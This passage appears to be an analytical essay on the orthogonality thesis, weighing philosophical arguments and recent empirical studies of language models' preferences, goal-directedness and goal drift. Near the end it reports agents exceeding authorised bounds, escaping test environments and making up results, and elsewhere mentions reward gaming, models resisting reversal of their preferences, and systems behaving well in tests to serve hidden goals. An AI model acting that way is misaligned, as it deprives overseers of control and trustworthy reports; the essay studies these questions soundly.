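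### Does Häggström's reply succeed?

Müller and Cannon list four ways to defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence. A superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect without ever revising them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

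Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever we can. He also rules out that it would revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he takes a machine's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it would reflect on its final goals at least sometimes, though it is unclear how often. But he thinks it would rarely or never revise them, except in special cases like the threat from the more powerful AI.

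Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may be able to come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will keep it from believing so. Häggström says the same about the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

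This is more than Häggström needs, and it isn't very convincing. Müller and Cannon told their online readers that by "utility" they meant the balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence could understand the word in that sense and agree that killing everyone would be terrible. Häggström gives a better reply a little later, when he supposes that the machine knows that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. He says it would probably answer "Yes, but so what", because it cares about winning at Go.

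With that reply, Häggström defeats the charge that the argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence". We can use general intelligence in both premises. The machine then knows everything we know about ethics, but Müller and Cannon still have to show that this knowledge would change its goal. They do consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation, but they treat this possibility as an extra assumption that would replace the orthogonality thesis. It is better to see it as one way for the thesis to be true.

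Häggström is less successful in showing that a real superintelligence would keep its goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that switched must have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". But by this standard, nothing a machine did could count as giving up its final goal for a better one. He admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

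He also suggests that people are flexible because they are confused about what they want, and that the nearest human equivalent to the machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor mother. The comparison isn't very good, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, while a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such wish.

Even if reflection would eventually change the machine's mind, it might come too late. One of the online readers imagined a machine that is too busy with Go to think about ethics. It destroys all life and fills galaxies with computers, and 30 million years later it reflects and realises that Go doesn't matter.

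### If there are moral facts

Müller and Cannon's critics assume that a machine can know what is right and not care. Danaher's motivating belief objection challenges this assumption. If some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and a superintelligence has more true beliefs than we do, it may be unable to keep a bad goal. One of Bostrom's replies is that a highly intelligent machine might not have these beliefs. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher compares this reply to an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who points out that natural selection favors whatever helps an animal survive, and that false beliefs sometimes do. For example, someone who wrongly believes that all mushrooms are poisonous will avoid the ones that are.

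Danaher thinks AI developers would probably want their systems to have true beliefs. But Bostrom needs only the claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs about morality in particular. That seems right for a machine that makes paperclips. It would discover a mistake about the strength of steel when its paperclips snapped, but a mistake about whether killing is bad wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it made.

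Bostrom also replies that a powerful system might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as "like" a belief. He has some sympathy with the motivating belief objection, but thinks it is uncertain enough, and the stakes high enough, that we should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

According to Häggström, the objection requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's approach and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive".

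The ideas behind the Tall Order are fairly popular among specialists. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. So between about 7% and 41% favoured both. The figure would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the actual figure is probably lower.

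Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Even if a moral judgement did motivate it, the motive could be too weak to outweigh its other desires.

Dung's main reply to internalism applies even to the strong view. A professor might write excellent books on ethics and give good moral advice, but feel no pull to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because he uses the word "ought" only to report what other people call right. So internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns us all into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it wasn't sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

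A moral realist could answer that someone who isn't moved by the wrongness of killing has failed to understand it, so the machine lacks a piece of knowledge and isn't superintelligent. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a machine might lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts and still be superb at prediction and planning. We would then have to call it something other than superintelligent, but it would be no less dangerous.

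Even if the Tall Order holds, it might not save us. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence that discovered this would want to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up nearly all the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, to maximising pleasure.

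Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. Suppose it has a 25% chance of being true, and that the risk of catastrophe is zero if it is true and 20% if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 20% = 15%. So uncertainty about moral facts lowers the risk, but to eliminate the risk we would need to be sure that the Tall Order was true and that morality favoured our survival.

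Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always ends at the one true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a case between these extremes, with a few dozen possible end points, some good for us and some terrible. Designers would then have to work out which starting points lead to the good ones.

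### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit describes a preference that he thinks is irrational. He imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about what either will be like. If final goals can be irrational, then perhaps wanting only paperclips is irrational too, and a superintelligence wouldn't have that goal.

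Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. The philosopher Sharon Street looks more closely at how he would have to live. She imagines a woman called Hortense who shares his indifference and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she needs to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But she will still remember the plan on Tuesday, so she also has to outwit a future self who knows everything she knows.

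In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Steve Petersen argues that the case of Hortense is a problem for Bostrom. Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week. This violates goal-content integrity, so by Bostrom's standards she is bad at pursuing her goals.

That is a fair point about Hortense, but it doesn't extend to the paperclip machine. Hortense has trouble because she wants different things on different days, while the machine's goal stays the same, so it never has to plot against itself. Street also describes a stranger being who could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without conflict, because every Tuesday it changes so that it still feels pain but doesn't mind it. Hortense's case therefore shows only that some odd goals are hard to live with.

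### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen argues, more ambitiously, that a superintelligence might become ethical by working out what its goal means. The instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it would snap in use. It also leaves open whether something counts as a paperclip if it could never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn part of its final goal.

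It isn't obvious how anyone could learn a final goal. If the machine adjusts its goal for a reason, that reason seems to be a further goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". His solution is for the machine to aim for coherence, making its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as it can. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal. People do something similar when they try to work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say that he has always wanted to be happy and has found a better way, or that he has a new final goal. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two.

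He then argues that coherence leads to ethics, in several steps:

- To carry out a plan, the machine needs its future selves to share its goal.
- Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant. Both belong to what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread", which a shared goal holds together.
- The thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine. The machine will ask why they wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones.
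- The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's.
- So the machine will look for the most coherent way to combine all these goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

He is right that the goal needs interpretation, but a machine that is unsure what its goal means won't necessarily be cautious. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that only usable paperclips count and a 40% chance that any wire of the right shape does. It has two plans:

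| Plan | Usable paperclips | Wires of the right shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave people alone | 1 million | 1 million |
| Use people as raw material | 0 | 1 trillion |

Bostrom's preferred method for learning values, as Petersen describes it, is to average over the possible goals, weighting each by the machine's confidence in it. If the machine averages the raw numbers, leaving people alone scores 1 million and using them scores 0.4 × 1 trillion = 400 billion. The less likely interpretation determines the choice because its numbers are much larger. If the machine first rescales each interpretation so that its best plan scores 1, leaving people alone scores about 0.6 and using them scores 0.4. So our survival could depend on how the designers put different goals on a common scale, which they can't work out from coherence alone.

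The step from the machine's successors back to its designers is also doubtful. The machine needs its successors to share its goal because they will pursue it, but it doesn't need to share the goals of its designers, whose work is finished. It has reason to consult them only if its goal already refers to what they meant.

Petersen admits that his argument may not apply to a superintelligence with a goal simple enough to specify in full, such as maximising the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. He also says that his argument relies on several claims that are plausible individually but much less plausible in combination. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, which is roughly the chance that six independent claims are all true if each is 82% likely.

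### Full autonomy

Totschnig builds on Petersen's point about meaning. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but for philosophers since Kant, an autonomous agent chooses its own goal. Totschnig thinks a general AI could be autonomous in this fuller sense. He objects to the assumption that an agent's beliefs are entirely separate from its ultimate goals. The two do seem separate in existing machines, because engineers could program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs just as they program it to drive safely. But a general intelligence understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so when the picture changes, the goal may change too.

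Suppose people in an earlier century had told a machine to protect everyone's soul. If it later concluded that there are no souls, clever planning could not get it back to that goal. It would have to protect something else, such as people's minds, or give up.

Bostrom allows for such cases in a footnote, saying that an agent whose picture of the world changes might rewrite its goal to preserve the original one. That may work for paperclips, since a machine that learned new physics would still find pieces of bent wire where it expected them. Goals like "protect souls" or "promote freedom" are much more likely to change when they are rewritten.

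Totschnig also argues that whether an agent considers its goal valid depends on how it understands the world. According to a later commentary on *Fully Autonomous AI*, he thinks an intelligent system's values would control how it changed its goals. This seems to describe people well. A soldier may stop fighting when he learns what his side has done, because he values decency more than victory. But his values then play the role that Bostrom assigns to final goals. If a machine valued only making paperclips, it would have no basis for judging them worthless, whatever it learned about the world.

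The Ethics Blog (2022) credits Totschnig with helping us assess future AI more realistically, but suggests that he still uses AI as a "projection screen for human self-images". Critics of the paperclip story say it projects today's narrow programs onto the future, and Totschnig replaces these with a being that examines its own life as a thoughtful person would. The blog's complaint is a fair warning against assuming that a general intelligence must be like us. But Totschnig claims only that we can't rule out a fully autonomous AI, and the complaint doesn't show that we can.

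### Does learning to think teach morality?

Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that intelligence and moral sensitivity may have a common source. If engineers added ethics to a finished intelligence, they could presumably remove it without harming the intelligence, but removing it from a mind that developed both together might seriously damage the rest of that mind.

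His evidence comes largely from how people develop. A baby depends on the adults around her, so she has to learn to predict what they will do, which requires representing what they want and believe as well as what she wants. By age three or four, children question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves, although popular culture often portrays them as brilliant and controlled.

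Railton acknowledges that people with a "Machiavellian" personality can be intelligent and successful, but he thinks they exploit communities that other people have built. In experiments where people decide whether to trust one another with money, Machiavellians are more likely to follow the selfish strategy of economic theory. No known human community mostly behaves this way, and the communities that cooperate best are the furthest from it. He makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own for strategic advantage.

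This is a good reason to expect that an AI that learns by working with people will understand them well. It is less clear that the AI would care about them, since a con man also has to understand what his victims want. Railton says a system could give other people's goals intrinsic weight when it compares plans, but something would have to cause it to do so, and it could predict people well without giving their goals that weight. A thousand copies of a paperclip machine would also share their data readily, because they all have the same goal, and they could be an excellent scientific community with no concern for anyone else.

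Railton also thinks it would be more dangerous to build highly capable machines that can't question their goals than to build ones that can. In 2003 Bostrom recommended nearly the opposite, a machine that would always keep a friendly goal. Which is safer depends largely on whether the designers get the goal right. A machine that questions its goal might abandon a good one, but it also has a chance of noticing if the designers made a mistake.

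Dung replies to Railton and to Müller and Cannon in the same way. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, and able to reconsider its goal. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to act on what it works out. Dung accepts that Railton's view conflicts with the spirit of the orthogonality thesis, since if Railton is right, a superintelligence would be likely, though not certain, to have moral goals.

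Dung also has to explain why people revise their final goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very persuasive, because people on hunger strike treat food as less important than their cause, and few of us would call breathing the purpose of our lives. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from us because of how developers make them, is better.

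Within limits, developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems trained to play video games scored more by going round in circles than by playing as the games' designers intended. Dung takes this as some evidence that skill and goals are independent in systems trained this way, but he warns that it may not apply to systems that learn by other methods.

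He thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train a system with the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. Perhaps a system that cared only about its score in one game would never learn to run a laboratory. If so, great intelligence would require a richer set of goals than the paperclip machine has. But these might be goals like satisfying curiosity and finishing difficult tasks, and a machine could have both without caring what happened to us.

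## How single-minded are today's AI systems?

Researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that write essays, repair software and work through long tasks on their own. Developers train these language models first to predict text and then to earn high scores on tasks. The models are the best evidence we have about the goals such training produces, though none is a superintelligence.

We should distinguish whether a system has consistent preferences, whether it keeps to a goal, and whether it sacrifices other things for that goal. Suppose a woman always prefers chess to football, but abandons half her chess games and has never missed dinner for a tournament. Her preference is consistent, but she isn't persistent, and she gives up almost nothing for chess. A paperclip maximiser would consistently prefer paperclips, keep pursuing them and sacrifice everything else for them.

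### Choosing between A and B

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have surprisingly consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable systems.

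They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 2, a kayak has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference between them averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If utilities calculated from some of the answers also predict the others, the model's preferences are consistent. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

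Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairwise questions are circular, so a model that answered at random would give circular answers 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

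These results fit the idea that more capable systems become more like expected utility maximisers. But a maximiser's utility can depend on many things, and the utilities in this study covered pets, policies and human lives. When the researchers varied the quantity of something, utility tended to rise with its logarithm, so going from 10 to 20 added as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Diminishing returns like these can lead a maximiser to divide its land between factories and forest.

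Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences would be reversed, which resembles goal-content integrity. However, the models were only answering questions about those futures, and the researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

### When a model can decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that forcing the model to choose created this kind of ranking. In its tests, GPT-4o also favoured some countries when it compared the value of lives on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

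Other models also avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answer options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Several of the models were small, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

Forcing an AI system to choose between two options can reveal a preference that it doesn't report when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright. An employer may likewise sincerely say that he treats all applicants alike and still favour men whenever he has to choose between two good candidates. But the preference may be slight, and a forced choice doesn't show whether it matters to the system. A man who always takes the blue cup over an otherwise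 identical one doesn't necessarily care much about blue cups.

A forced choice also can't reveal a preferential gap, like that of the woman who couldn't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album. A model with a gap still has to pick "A" or "B". If it picks each half the time, it looks indifferent, and if it has a habit of picking one, it looks like it has a preference.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

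In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required each model to do the task it chose, which made the choice matter a little more. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was greater in more capable models.

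In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product or making an ethical judgement, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them had the strongest preference for questions that called for the kind of thing models write when they can write anything. A model's preferences were typically strong enough that it would choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97% of the time.

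As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger and less circular preferences. But Wang and colleagues had to correct for a strong tendency in several models to pick options based on their position. They also cite Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate consistency. The most capable model Wang and colleagues tested was GPT 5.4, and companies have released stronger ones since. Even if the results hold for those, a dislike of sorting lists and a taste for explaining things are closer to ordinary work preferences than to fanaticism.

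A preference can also be consistent without motivating anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first inferred seven models' preferences from forced choices like those in *Utility Engineering*. The resulting utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

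If the models cared about the outcomes in the way people care about prizes, they should have written better entries for outcomes they had ranked highly. They didn't, although other changes to the instructions did affect their work:

| Instructions compared | How often the first produced the better entry, leaving out ties |
| --- | --- |
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well or not urging it | 76.8% |
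| Calling it "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could evidently write better, since urging them to do well had a large effect. They might not have believed that a sponsor would pay, but the harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring what the instructions said about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and a preference that doesn't affect an essay might still affect something else.

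This weakens the case for treating the fitted utilities as final goals, which on Bostrom's view may have to influence an agent's decisions. The ranking predicts which of two outcomes these models will pick, but it apparently doesn't lead them to work harder for the one they prefer. A paperclip machine with that kind of preference would choose paperclips in a questionnaire but put no extra effort into making them.

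### Consistently wrong or erratic?

We can also learn about a system's goals from its mistakes. A machine's errors should be consistent if it is pursuing the wrong goal, but varied if it is merely confused. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this idea to ask how more capable systems will fail. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or took part in its fellowship programme.

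They split a system's error into bias, which measures how far off it is on average, and variance, which measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose that three machines each cut four pieces of wire that should be 10 cm long. If we measure error by the average squared distance from 10 cm, it equals the bias squared plus the variance:

| Machine | Lengths (cm) | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
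| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| B | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Machine A cuts as if its goal were 12 cm. Machine B's cuts are the right length on average but erratic. Machine C makes half as much error as A, but a larger share of its error is erratic. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In a multiple-choice test, a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that chooses a different answer each time has high variance.

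The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. More capable systems have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error.

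Hard questions take longer, so the difficulty of the questions might have explained this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual were considerably more erratic, although they were about as accurate. By contrast, telling a model in advance that it could reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4.

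Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

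Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. The evidence for this is limited because nearly all their tasks had a correct answer that the researchers knew. A model can answer chemistry questions erratically because they are hard for it, whatever its goals. Even a paperclip maximiser that needed to pass a chemistry exam to make more paperclips might do no better. The researchers partly addressed this by letting the models assign probabilities to the answers, so an unsure model could indicate its uncertainty every time.

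The share of error due to variance also doesn't measure how large the error is. A superintelligence could fail rarely and still kill us if half of its failures came from consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable.

These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A man can always prefer Rome to Leeds and still make a different mistake every time he fills in a long tax return. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most erratic behaviour in long tasks. A machine would have to stay consistent over very long tasks to turn the Earth into paperclip factories, though it could correct its errors along the way. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini,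 the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them removed about 97% of it. Averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated, such as launching a rocket.

### Do they keep to a goal?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models fully use their abilities when given a goal, to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give a 15 cm tower on average. If the model measured the blocks as well as it did in a separate test, it would build a 17 cm tower. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

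The measurements in these tasks were noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. All the models took fewer measurements when they were building a tower than when they only had to measure a block. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

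The models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and most of them were also more willing to rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues ran the eight models in March and April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

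They also measured only whether a model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it might then skip measurements to serve that goal instead. It is hard to tell a competing goal from a habit, as with the man who answers work emails all weekend.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. About 97% of its moves were the best available on the smallest maps (7 squares by 7), compared with about 79% on maps of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal and not just to a familiar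 layout.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal, so it could pursue an instrumental goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, which a single-minded agent would not have done. It made few bad moves in this maze, but 75% of them were towards the useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to pick up keys is a bit like our taste for sweet things, which persists even when they have no calories.

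The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct how the model represented each square of the maze, using the numbers inside the model. The network was correct about 75% of the time on medium-sized mazes. On average, about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the reconstructed map, so the model often seemed to be heading for the goal but representing the maze inaccurately. Another network could predict the model's next move about two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter by guessing.

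These results give more hope of reading a system's goals from its internal workings than Rajcic and Søgaard's failed attempt with small networks did. But information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. The model's moves changed only when Arghal and colleagues altered the numbers at every layer of the network at once, and they say they haven't established a causal link. They also tested only one model and told it which goal to pursue.

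Reaching a square in a maze takes a few dozen moves at most, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied whether agents keep to their instructions over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They looked for drift when agents faced competing goals and after agents had spent time on an instrumental goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to fund a hospital might first have to earn money, and then keep earning it when it should be paying for the hospital.

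All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to keep adapting over a long time and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. This seemed to be partly because they increasingly continued the patterns in their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It cites a simulation where language models run a vending machine business and even capable ones can fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens.

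These agents evidently didn't protect their goals well, contrary to what goal-content integrity might lead us to expect. They may have lacked the foresight to do so, or they may never have had the goal in a sense that gave them reason to protect it. Newer models have replaced those of early 2025 and can work on much longer tasks, so drift may be less common now. But a model that works for longer also has more opportunities to drift.

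### What do they give up for a goal?

A machine that put paperclips ahead of everything else would not give up a single one to save a town. No amount of anything else would be worth as much to it as one more paperclip, so it would have no finite exchange rate between paperclips and other goods. *Utility Engineering* found only finite exchange rates, but it calculated them from logarithmic curves, which generally give a finite rate, so its method was not a good test for absolute priorities. More reassuringly, larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which they would gain power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. Size made no difference to how models ranked more peaceful kinds of power.

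In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, the models wrote worse entries when winning would pay for something harmful, and sometimes refused to write at all. They gave up some success at the task, which a fanatic would not do. The researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may only show that the training worked.

Agents don't always hold back like this outside such experiments. In an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents persisted in a task beyond its authorised bounds, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from several leading developers did what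 their users didn't want, escaped from test environments or made up results.

All this is hard to dismiss as confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares expected training to strengthen the habit of finding ways round obstacles, which can include rules. But we can't tell from the 44 incidents how often agents behave like this without also knowing how many tasks they carried out without trouble. Persisting in a task also doesn't show that an agent has a goal that will outlast the task. Like people, agents can be too persistent in one task and too easily distracted in another.

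### Amodei's objection

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He objects to the "hidden assumption" that AI systems must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", as quoted by a commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the essay.

The commenter replies that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. An AI might have a utility function with many terms, each with a ceiling. If some terms approach their ceilings more slowly than others, the AI will use nearly all its resources for the slowest one. It would then behave much like a monomaniac despite having many goals.

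To see how this could happen, suppose that a machine divides land between forest (*f* units) and paperclip factories (*c* units), and that its utility is:

*f* ÷ (*f* + 1) + *c* ÷ (*c* + 1,000,000)

Neither term can reach 1. The forest term reaches 0.99 at 99 units of land, and the factory term reaches it at 99 million. If the machine has 100 units, it leaves all of them as forest, because the first factory would add almost nothing. If it has a trillion, it uses about 99.9% of them for factories.

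The machine still leaves about a billion units as forest, so "monomaniacal" slightly overstates the case. A similar term for human welfare might protect us just as well, if someone could define it properly. The argument also assumes that the AI maximises a utility function. Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that the models they tested do this, at least for the preferences we can elicit by asking.

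Amodei's objection works well against Bostrom's examples, in which he stipulates a single final goal, but not against everyone who expects disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect training to produce a mixture of strange preferences. According to an abstract of the essay, Amodei (2026) himself still counts AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals among the main risks. He also fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, and that governments will use it to establish totalitarian rule. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him comparing powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He thinks such a country would clearly be dangerous, which it could be without having any single goal.

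### From today's models to a superintelligence

The machine with the forest also shows how a small test can mislead us. If we gave it 100 units of land, we would think it was devoted to trees. With a trillion units and the same utility function, it would cover nearly all the land with factories. Researchers have tested language models on blocks, mazes, essays and questionnaires, but nobody has been able to test one that had the power to act unopposed. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system with bad goals might behave well in a test because doing so served those goals.

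Developers are also trying to remove some of the weaknesses that make today's systems unlike the paperclip machine. A company that pays for an AI agent to run its accounts wants it to keep following its instructions and checking figures until the work is done. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could use the measure of goal-directedness in their paper to train models to be more goal-directed. If that worked, their finding that models don't fully use their abilities to pursue a goal would no longer be true, partly because of their own paper.

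We also can't just extend the trends. In two of the studies, preferences became more consistent as models became more capable, while larger models' errors on the hardest questions became, if anything, more erratic. A superintelligence might continue either trend, both or neither. Training that rewarded success over months of work could select for a kind of persistence no one has yet observed.

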